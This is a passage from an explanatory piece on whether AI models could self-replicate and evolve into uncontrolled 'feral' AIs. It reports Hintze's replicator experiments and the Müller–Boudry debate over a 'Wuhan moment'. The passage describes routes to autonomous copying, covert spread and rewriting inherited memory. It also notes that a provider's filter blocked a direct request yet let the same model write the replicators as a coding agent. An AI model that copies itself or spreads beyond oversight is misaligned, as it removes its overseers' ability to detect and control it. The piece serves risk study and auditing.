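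None of this is evolution yet, because selection cannot act on identical copies, and agents can spread a trick by communicating, without leaving descendants. Müller and colleagues agree, but warn that self-copying could make evolution possible. Making one copy is also easier than sustaining a population, which requires each copy to obtain and keep computing power.

Hintze provides newer evidence on what is missing. The experiments used language models that are tiny by current standards, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each model wrote a program that trained the next model, and its writing mistakes served as mutations. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 could not reproduce because almost any change to the code broke it. After Hintze added comments that the computer ignores, a harmless mutation appeared, and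 all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. Further experiments showed that selection could improve such models and adapt them to narrow niches.

Larger models can write these replicators, even if they can't yet reproduce that way themselves. Five of nine leading models wrote a program whose offspring also reproduced, while none of the 18 smaller models Hintze ran locally did. The provider's filter did not stop Claude Opus 5.5 from writing all the programs for the main experiments as a coding agent, but it blocked the request when Hintze asked the same model for one directly.

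Hintze also had one of the smallest pretrained language models, Qwen3-0.6B, train a child model on its own output. Even at that size, training took billions of words or word pieces and days on specialised chips, and the child model acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze judges this method of reproduction technically and economically infeasible for a large model at present, and expects that the computing a current large model needs would make its covert spread easy to detect. Selection may also limit evolution. Because most mutations are harmful, selection favours accurate copying, and a language model can reduce its copying errors to zero. A model that did so could still spread but could no longer adapt.

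The dispute over a "Wuhan moment" for AI is partly about how much warning there would be. Boudry objected to the phrase because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have bred AIs from the start. Müller and colleagues answered that the phrase referred to the chance to act beforehand, since the routes by which animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic and stricter rules could have narrowed them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route then, or could do so now for feral AIs. If he is right, that is a reason to restrict autonomous copying, which every route to feral AI requires, rather than try to block each route separately.

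One inexpensive and largely untested route is to copy a model's weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on inherited text that varies. Hintze did not try this, which takes one training run per copy. An agent may not need even that training run, because its weights can stay identical while its prompt and memory change. The agents in the invented company already inherit both. An auditor should therefore look first for agents that can both start their own copies and pass on a memory that they rewrite.
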